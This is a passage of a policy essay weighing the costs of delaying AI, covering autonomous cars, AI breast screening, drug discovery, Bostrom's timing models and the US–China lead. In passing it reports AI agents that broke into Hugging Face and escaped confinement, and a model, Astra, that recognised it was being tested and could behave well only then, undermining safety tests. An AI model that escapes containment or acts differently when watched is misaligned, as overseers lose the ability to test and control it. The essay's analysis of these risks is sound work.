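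Requiring every company to report how far its cars drive would show whether other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's, without delaying any deployment. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or for Amazon's Zoox because companies do not have to report this mileage. Its president says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### AI-assisted breast screening

A large randomised trial supports Frazier's example of breast cancer. From April 2021 to December 2022, Swedish researchers in the MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of mammogram reading. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

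Hernström and colleagues reported the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists working with the software found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the control group, with almost no increase in false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The MASAI researchers published the main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, since these are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This showed that the software was at least no worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

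The estimated harm from a delay depends heavily on which of these measures is used. For a programme that screens a million women a year, a one-year delay means about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening but only about 210 more cancers between screenings, and the second number could be zero. Some of the extra cancers found with the software would have turned up at the next screening, and a few would never have caused harm. They included 23 that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some cancers of that kind never become dangerous. Nobody yet knows how many deaths the software prevents. The time it saves radiologists is much better established, and may matter more in places where women wait months for a result.

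Most of the time between the start of the trial and its main result was spent gathering evidence. Researchers had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers that screening missed, and no change in AI law would have shortened that. American regulators cleared a version of the same software in 2018, years before there was any trial of this size. Britain, which the AI Act doesn't cover, announced a trial of AI in breast screening in 2025, with nearly 700,000 women. If countries without the Act are still testing the software, the Act probably isn't the cause of the delay.

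The Act could still add delay later. Its high-risk requirements do not yet apply to such devices because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The original law let the organisation that certifies a medical device check the AI requirements at the same time. If that works as intended, *r* and *s* overlap and the added delay may be short, but a shortage of qualified certifiers could make it long.

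Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy centre, argues that delaying AI through regulation will cause deaths. He cites a finding that waiting eight more weeks for breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%. That figure measures the effect of a longer wait between diagnosis and surgery, so it applies to an AI rule only if the AI would have shortened that wait. A screening tool mostly affects when doctors find the cancer. His better argument is that high-risk uses already have regulators, so a second set of requirements has to be justified by what it adds.

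### Drug discovery

Williamson writes that Google DeepMind hopes to cut the average time for discovering a new drug from five years to two, but that clinical trials are compulsory no matter how a company found the drug. In a 2016 survey of drug companies, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen put the average time from the first human trial to American approval at about eight years. Even if DeepMind succeeds, the whole process would shrink from about 13 years to about ten.

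One of the most advanced examples shows the same pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for a fatal lung disease and a molecule to attack it, which it says took about 18 months. It announced the molecule in early 2021. The first evidence that it might help patients came in November 2024, when the company announced the main results of a 12-week trial of 71 people. Getting from the molecule to that result took more than twice as long as finding the target and the molecule. The full results appeared in a journal in June 2025, and larger trials still had to follow.

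The AI Act hardly touches this work, since it exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research. A rule on frontier models might touch it, if the next general model would be much better at chemistry. Suppose that a new model would cut the design stage from five years to two, and that a government pauses the release of such models for *g* years. A company can either start at once with the old tools and finish in five years, or wait for the new model and finish in *g* + 2. The added delay for that drug is

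min(5, *g* + 2) − 2 = min(3, *g*)

If a new AI model would cut the design stage of a drug from five years to two, a one-year pause on the model would delay the drug by one year. A ten-year pause would delay it by three, because chemists could finish the design with older tools. If existing AI has already cut the design stage to three years, a pause can delay the drug by at most one year. If only the new model could find the drug, the delay is as long as the pause. Slower design also means that the same number of chemists produces fewer drugs. In every case, the pause harms patients who would have taken the drug about ten years from now, so officials would be unlikely to notice the mistake in time to correct it.

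### What happened in Europe

Regulators have already delayed some digital products, and economists have measured the results. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, led about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. They estimate that in the long run the law reduced the value people get from apps by about a third.

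Many of the lost apps had few users, so losing a third of all apps was less harmful than it sounds. The halving of new apps probably matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and having fewer new ones means losing some future successes along with the failures. Sam Peltzman made a similar argument about drugs that never reached the market in the 1960s.

The study is good evidence against Prainsack and Forgó's claim that regulation does not itself stifle innovation. But Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any gains in privacy, and their long-run figure comes from a market model rather than a direct count. Lost apps are also a poor guide to the harm from losing medical tools, because most apps have close substitutes and almost none save lives.

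For AI products, the companies' launch dates show how long Europeans waited:

| Product | United States | EU | Delay | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months | Competition |

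Levine writes that the AI Act is already discouraging leading developers from launching products in Europe. But in these three cases the companies or regulators cited other laws, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all three launches. Critics are right that regulation delayed AI products in Europe, but these examples concern data protection and competition law.

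Companies partly choose these delays. Apple delayed a launch in the EU, saying that the rule on opening its systems to competitors could endanger users' privacy, but the rule did not forbid the launch. A company that dislikes a law has some reason to make customers notice the law's effects, so its explanation for a delay needs checking.

People also found substitutes when Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work of over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, and use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. The ban therefore caused a brief loss, and it shows why the formula subtracts *e*. When ChatGPT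 returned, OpenAI had added an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data, but a study of programmers' output doesn't measure the value of those changes.

### What a rule on frontier models leaves available

The three main cases suggest that the kind of rule matters more than how strict it is. A rule on uses, such as New York's requirement for a human driver, can block a benefit completely while doing nothing about the most capable models. A rule on frontier models leaves Waymo's cars on the road and mammogram software in the clinic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mammogram software needs far less, and Prainsack and Forgó say that fewer than 20 companies reached the threshold in 2024.

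An order to shut down a model under the AI Kill Switch Act would take away a system that people already use, perhaps including hospitals that had built other tools on it. A badly drafted definition of "advanced model" could also catch specialised systems. Otherwise, a licence deprives people only of the new model's improvement over the old one, for as long as the review lasts. That improvement may be tiny for writing an email but large for finding security holes before criminals do.

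Existing AI systems might still bring large benefits during a long pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, claims in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) that current systems could support years of economic growth while developers paused. The history of electrification makes this plausible. Paul David's article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. Levine himself says that regulation most threatens the spread of AI through the economy, which a pause on new frontier models would not directly prevent.

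A pause in AI development can reduce output even if the economy keeps growing, because growth might have been faster without it. Suppose AI would add 1.5% a year to output if development continued, but 1% a year if companies had only current systems. After five years, the economy would be about 2.5% smaller than without the pause. For a $30 trillion economy, that is roughly $750 billion in the fifth year alone.

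Hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt current systems partly because the systems make mistakes. If the next model were more reliable, a pause would slow the adoption of AI as well as its improvement. Supporters of a pause could exempt work on reliability, but a model that makes fewer mistakes on long tasks is also more capable, so officials would struggle to separate the two kinds of work. A pause could reduce investment if companies stopped building data centres because they expected no better models to run in them, or increase it if companies reorganised their work around tools that had stopped changing every few months.

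Some benefits, such as the cure for ageing that Bostrom hopes for, may need abilities that no current system has. A pause would delay these benefits for as long as it lasted, however well people used existing systems.

The cost of a pause grows faster than its length because the gap in output widens every year. At the growth rates above, a one-year pause would cost about 0.5% of one year's output while it lasted, and a ten-year pause would cost about 27%, over 50 times as much. This assumes that the difference in growth stays constant. The difference would probably start smaller, while companies were still learning to use the models they had, and grow as they ran out of new uses for them.

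## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

If a pause postponed a cure for ageing, some people would die waiting for it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of humanity. If advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the chance of human extinction, for instance from 5% to 5.75%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the equivalent rise would be 0.075 points.

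More generally, let *f* be the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. A delay of *y* years saves more present lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

0.75 × *f* × *y* percentage points

| Delay | If AI would end all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| One month, for tests | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| Six months, for a licence | 0.4 points | 0.04 points |
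| Two years | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Ten years | 7.5 points | 0.75 points |

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million will reject every delay in the table, because no rule can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts it at 10% can accept most of them, but only if people use the time to make AI safer. (A government that followed maximin would skip the sum, since maximin ignores probabilities.)

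This calculation probably overstates the harm of delay. It assumes that the benefits arrive immediately, although new medicines need trials, and that a rule delays advanced AI for as long as the rule is in force. It also leaves out people who might be born later.

### The surgery argument

Bostrom warned in 2002 that nobody can learn from an error that ends civilisation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when such a risk might be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die without it. He thinks this is a better analogy for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

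He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be a person's yearly chance of dying without it and *m*<sub>1</sub> the chance after a successful launch. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises the expected length of people's lives, adjusted for quality, if the risk that it kills everyone is below

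1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years of life. If the quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk is 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

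The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years by 3% annually. Applying that rate to the same choice lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little, though 44% is still a much higher risk than most people would want to take.

Few supporters of AI regulation want to give up superintelligence forever, so a choice between building it and never building it gives a legislator little guidance. The paper's discussion of how long to wait is more useful.

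### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk of a catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed proportion every year. If *r* is that rate of decline, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

If the risk is already below this level, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year (which makes *r* about 0.105, because the model compounds continuously). The best time to launch is then when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about eight months. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about two and a half years. If research reduced it by only 1% a year, immediate launch would be best, because the risk would fall too slowly to justify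 waiting. The longest waits come when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

Bostrom then adds discounting and a better quality of life. For the same case, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his model gives these results:

| Assumptions | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2 years and 8 months |
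| 3% discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | None |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. It shortens the wait when life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

The basic model assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which affects all these results. This assumption produces the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year, over three times the real number. Most people have a low risk of dying now and a high one decades later, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

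With the real annual death rate of 0.75%, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk of catastrophe falls to about 6%. This correction lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for the aging of today's population. It matters less with discounting and a life after launch that is twice as good, since the wait then grows from nothing to about two and a half years. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually short therefore depends largely on how much better life would be after launch.

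He also allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from research in health economics, which makes the waits longer without changing the overall pattern. That value describes a fairly bold person, who would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. More cautious people would wait longer.

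People of different ages would also disagree about when to launch. Assuming rough American death rates and no change in the quality of life, an 80-year-old in the same example should want to launch at once, while a 20-year-old should be willing to wait more than 20 years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would move faster. He rejects the view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour a longer wait, because he thinks it confuses the hardships of old age with a limit on how much life is worth having.

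### Pausing just before deployment

Bostrom's argument about when to pause depends on what safety researchers can study. Until developers build a superintelligent system, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can probe it in confinement and use it to help with the safety work. He expects that work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that.

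He therefore recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

Bostrom's advice assumes that the system stays confined while people study it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped. If a superintelligent system could also escape, much of the danger would come before the pause he recommends, and hurrying to reach that point would be a mistake.

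He also models safety tests. At the start of the pause nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and each test gives a warning with a probability equal to the true risk. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of its tests on average. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

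Current models already make such tests less informative. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% risk of catastrophe. If it passes one of Bostrom's tests, the chance that its risk is 80% falls from 50% to 17%. If it recognises half the tests and always behaves well in those, a pass lowers that chance only to 38%.

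Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if decision-makers act on the results. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's calculation assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. It also assumes that a successful launch would almost certainly give people very long lives, which they would otherwise have little chance of getting.

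The mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the first assumption. In *Full speed ahead!*, he notes that the paper leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to debates about extinction. He thinks it also ignores what people want. Most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

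He points out that immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the model even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. In the basic version, this happens only if safety research makes almost no progress, so that waiting achieves almost nothing. But his objection to launching at such a risk doesn't depend on how often the model favors it.

Häggström proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, which is an awkward omission for the surgery analogy because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

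Readers who discussed the paper with Bostrom online raised similar points. They said that ordinary people want their children to flourish and the world to go on, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that caring about children is a reason to wait, but caring about elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to counting every possible future person equally. His critics answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

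The critics are right that even a modest concern for the future changes the result. Suppose someone values humanity's survival, apart from the lives of people alive today, *F* times as much as those lives. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay becomes 0.75 / (1 + *F*) percentage points. This halves the threshold if *F* is 1 and lowers it to about 0.07 points if *F* is 10, in which case a year's delay is worthwhile even if it makes extinction only slightly less likely.

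Bostrom told these readers that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the recommendations if confronted about them. Working out what a single moral view implies is reasonable, but anyone who quotes the 97% figure as a reason to reject an AI rule should say that the figure leaves out everyone not yet born.

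The other two assumptions are matters of fact, and a small extension of the calculation shows how much they matter. It gives both courses a chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise leaves people their usual 40 years:

| Chance of 1,400-year lives after a safe launch | Chance of getting them without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 100% | 10% | 87% |
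| 50% | 10% | 76% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 40% | 19% |

Doubt that superintelligence would greatly extend life makes little difference on its own, because even a small chance of living another 1,400 years is worth a lot compared with 40. The chance that medicine slows ageing without superintelligence matters more. Bostrom says that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. He adds that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

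Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on their book's website, recommends that people who fear death sign up for brain preservation as a better bet than superintelligence. It adds that, as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Bostrom agrees that better preservation would justify waiting longer. He thinks there is some chance that the existing technology already works, but hardly anyone uses it.

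Other readers objected that the paper counts extinction as the worst outcome, when a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. If such a future were as bad as 1,400 healthy years would be good, and every failure led to it, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom adjusts the risk in the other direction, because a misaligned AI (one with harmful goals) might not kill everybody. He argues that people could therefore tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, though this depends on how the survivors would live.

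### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's best-known article on delay, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He estimated that the galaxies nearest ours could support about 10<sup>23</sup> people, so humanity loses about 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives for every second it delays settling them. That is more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today.

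Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that the enormous value lost by delaying space colonization is mainly a reason to prioritize safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can influence delays of only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. A ten-year pause would give up one hundred-millionth of such a future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

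The two papers are consistent, since they answer the same question for different groups of people. The 2003 article already said that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of its conclusion. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a simpler model of the timing decision and expresses the difference as one number, the yearly danger of waiting. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and other causes have a yearly 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder notes that people who care mostly about their own survival face a greater yearly danger, and so will accept more risk than is best for humanity.

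With the real death rate, the figure for existing people was about 6%, so the disagreement between the two moral views matters most for risks between roughly 1% and 6%. Above 6%, waiting is better on both views, at least if a successful launch would lengthen life without improving it much. In that case, supporters of a pause who think the risk is 20% don't need to win the argument about future generations.

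### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. He assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use. People can stop using it at any time and keep their gains. He also assumes that a year of life is currently worth six times a person's annual consumption.

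Each extra year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs 1% of everyone's life, so people should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with more spending, and at some point they should stop. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| How much each further doubling of consumption is worth | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
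|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the one before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the one before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the one before | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If AI had a 2% chance of causing extinction each year, people should stop using it once a year of life is worth more than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so they should never start. Doubling the annual risk from 1% to 2% can therefore reduce the time people should use AI from 40 years to zero.

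People in rich countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer, which suggests that the lower rows are closer to the truth. In that case, growth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction. The tolerable risk is much higher when Jones lets AI reduce deaths too, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra spending. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year, halving their death rate would be worth up to a 25% chance of extinction, even if they became no richer.

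The case for speed is therefore much weaker if it rests only on economic growth than if it rests on AI defeating ageing, though the prediction about ageing is far more speculative. Jones's basic model also leaves out safety research, so in the model waiting never makes AI less dangerous. The model is useful for deciding whether to accept a given risk, but much less useful for judging whether a pause would reduce that risk.

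### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom's models treat timing as if someone could simply choose a date. He then lists more than a dozen ways a real pause could make things worse. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when one was needed. A badly designed rule could add paperwork without reducing danger. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less public oversight and perhaps less attention to safety. Enforcing a pause could require a system of control that a government later abuses.

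A failed campaign for a pause can cause some of these harms. If nothing terrible happens soon afterwards, people may stop listening to the campaigners. Bostrom accepts that failed campaigns can also help, for example by winning money for safety research as a compromise. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, so the list is most useful for checking a particular proposal.

One technical argument against a pause is that it would create an overhang. If companies kept making chips and improving algorithms during the pause, they could train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ended, giving people no time to adapt to the systems in between. An online commenter, yams, in *yams s shortform*, considers this argument nearly indefensible now, because AI progress has greatly accelerated chip production. A pause would therefore slow the growth of the chip stockpile too. That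 seems right for chips if the pause reduces demand for them, but researchers could still improve algorithms on paper.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, probably soon, since he estimates the current lead at a few months. He thinks a government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if public hostility to AI brought it about. A treaty with strict inspections could prevent secret military work, but it has the greatest risk of becoming permanent because development could not continue anywhere.

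### Could a pause become permanent?

On Bostrom's assumptions, never building superintelligence would be about 97% as bad for living people as extinction, because they would lose nearly all of the 1,400 years of life it could give them. Each percentage point of probability that a pause becomes permanent is therefore about as bad as one point of extinction risk. The delay from a two-year pause is as bad as 1.5 points. A 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent raises the total to about 2.5 points, and a 20% chance raises it to about 21. The chance that a short pause never ends can therefore matter much more than its planned length.

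In November 2026 two writers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about that chance. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding over-regulation, whose stakes are tiny in comparison. She also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is so valuable, she says, people probably won't forget about it.

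Three weeks later, wolajacy (2026) argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy claims that AI progress depends on better chips and rising investment. Investment relies on momentum, so a pause would scare investors away and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Only slow improvements in chips would then drive AI forward.

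Investors were nervous that autumn. Share indices for data centres and related cloud companies fell by 25 to 30% between 6 October and 3 November, according to Parkiet's *Przecena spółek AI to jeszcze nie koniec hossy*, a Polish market report. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later. Just before his return, the Nasdaq index was 18% below its high, according to the historian Niall Ferguson in *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI*.

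These falls support wolajacy's claim that AI investment is fragile, but they also weaken the case against a pause. Parkiet attributes the October fall to the cost of financing data centres, doubts about AI revenue and rising interest rates. If the boom might end for such reasons anyway, a pause would cause only part of the lost progress.

On wolajacy's own premises, even a severe AI winter would not be permanent, because chips would keep improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, cheaper chips would offset a tenfold cut in training investment in about eight years and a hundredfold cut in about 17. By the break-even sum, those delays would do as much harm as adding about 6 and 13 percentage points of extinction risk if AI would end all deaths, and a tenth as much if it would prevent a tenth of them. These harms are large, but much smaller than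 the harm of never building AI.

A permanent halt would need something more, such as a lasting political decision. Some past halts ended within a few years. Biologists stopped some kinds of genetic engineering in 1974 and allowed most of them again, with safety rules, within about two years. The American government suspended funding for certain dangerous virus experiments in 2014 and lifted the suspension in 2017. Others lasted decades. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987 and has never reopened them, and the United States kept its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land for more than 50 years. The short halts were narrow, and scientists wanted to resume the work. In the longer cases, the public was hostile to the technology and could use other kinds of power or slower planes instead. AI has far more money behind it than any of these technologies, which supports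 Grace's view, though a major accident could produce similar hostility.

Bostrom describes how a pause could continue without anyone wanting it to be permanent. Like a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water for another minute, officials might agree that the launch should happen, but always slightly later. Officials who are neither very old nor very ill also have less to lose by waiting than many of the people they govern. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that the danger is greater when one country or one international body controls the decision.

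The design of a pause affects how easily it could end. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would stop frontier development for only a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. That is about as much extra time as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, one of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describes a stop of perhaps ten years. Factories would make only chips that run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones.

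Members of the group explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would also phase out the chips that can train models, while people kept using existing AI. The pause would be hard to break, because anyone who cheated would need hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody makes any more. It would also be slow to end, because manufacturers would have to start making those chips again. The group suggests keeping some training chips in scientific centres under international control. These could preserve the ability to restart and let researchers continue the safety work that justifies the wait, but they would also hold the equipment that a government breaking the agreement would most want to seize.

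## Judging whether restraint would hand the lead to a less careful state

The last of the five objections to precaution is that a government which holds back its AI developers gives the lead to one that doesn't. Americans who make this argument nearly always mean China. They accept that advanced AI is dangerous and see that danger as a reason to hurry, so a supporter of a pause can't answer them just by pointing to the risk of catastrophe.

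The argument has five premises:

1. A rival is close behind.
2. It would not slow down too.
3. The rule would cost the leader more time than its lead.
4. The rival would be less careful.
5. Its lead would be worse than the danger of hurrying.

If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is about 33%. The real figure would be higher because the premises are somewhat correlated, since a state that refuses to slow down is probably also less careful. Still, people often accept the whole argument because the first premise is so plausible.

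### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the level American models have already reached. Its *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (January 2026) found that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and that every model at the top of the index in that period was American. In October 2025, Epoch also found that "open" models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used outside data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

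The average for open models can differ from the average for China, because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in 2023 and 2024. People often treat the two as the same because Chinese companies now make many of the best open models. Other comparisons are more favorable to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

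All of these figures are based on released models' test scores. Developers can train for the tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Companies also use unreleased models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face, so the real American lead may be longer. Nobody will know the exact size of today's gap until a Chinese model closes it.

The estimates also leave out computing power. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He was defending his government's chip policy, but few experts doubt that America has more and better chips. A country with fewer chips might train a model as good as last year's American one but be unable to run as many copies as America could. That would matter if thousands of copies were doing research or hacking.

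The first premise is therefore true of models but much less true of the capacity to use them. Chinese leaders' beliefs also matter. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that America is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### What a follower loses when the leader stops

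A seven-month lag means that the follower is where the leader was seven months ago. If the leader stopped, the follower could take longer than seven months to catch up, because followers get help from the company in front. They learn from published papers which methods work, and a successful product shows investors that a goal is achievable. Followers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which engineers call distillation.

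Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, says the White House has made a similar accusation against one of them, Moonshot AI. Anthropic and the American government both benefit if people believe these accusations, and neither has shown how much the copying helped the Chinese developers. American developers have also learned from Chinese ones, because DeepSeek published the methods behind its reasoning model in 2025.

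Distillation can bring a model close to its teacher's level, but it is much less useful for going further. If American companies paused, Chinese ones might therefore catch up quickly and then slow down. The American companies could also make copying harder by publishing less and monitoring their customers more closely.

### Working through a four-month lead

Suppose that the United States leads by four months and that both countries normally progress at the same speed. If America stops for *x* months while China continues at a fraction *v* of its normal speed, the American lead in months becomes

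4 − *v* × *x*

Consider three measures: a testing requirement that stops all American development for six weeks, a one-year pause that America adopts alone, and a pause that lasts only as long as China pauses too. If China cheats in the third case, and America takes two months to discover it and another month to restart, America loses three months.

| Measure | China continues at full speed | China continues at half speed | China stops too |
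|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week stop for testing | 2.5 months ahead | 3.25 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| One-year pause by America alone | 8 months behind | 2 months behind | 4 months ahead |
| Pause conditional on China's | 1 month ahead | 2.5 months ahead | 4 months ahead |

The third premise is false for the testing requirement. With America starting four months ahead, it is true for the unilateral one-year pause unless China slows to a third of its normal speed or less. If China moved at full speed until it caught up and then at half speed, because it had nobody left to copy, it would finish the year four months ahead, compared with eight at full speed throughout. If America started seven months ahead, which is Epoch's average lag, and China moved at half speed throughout, America would still be a month ahead after the pause.

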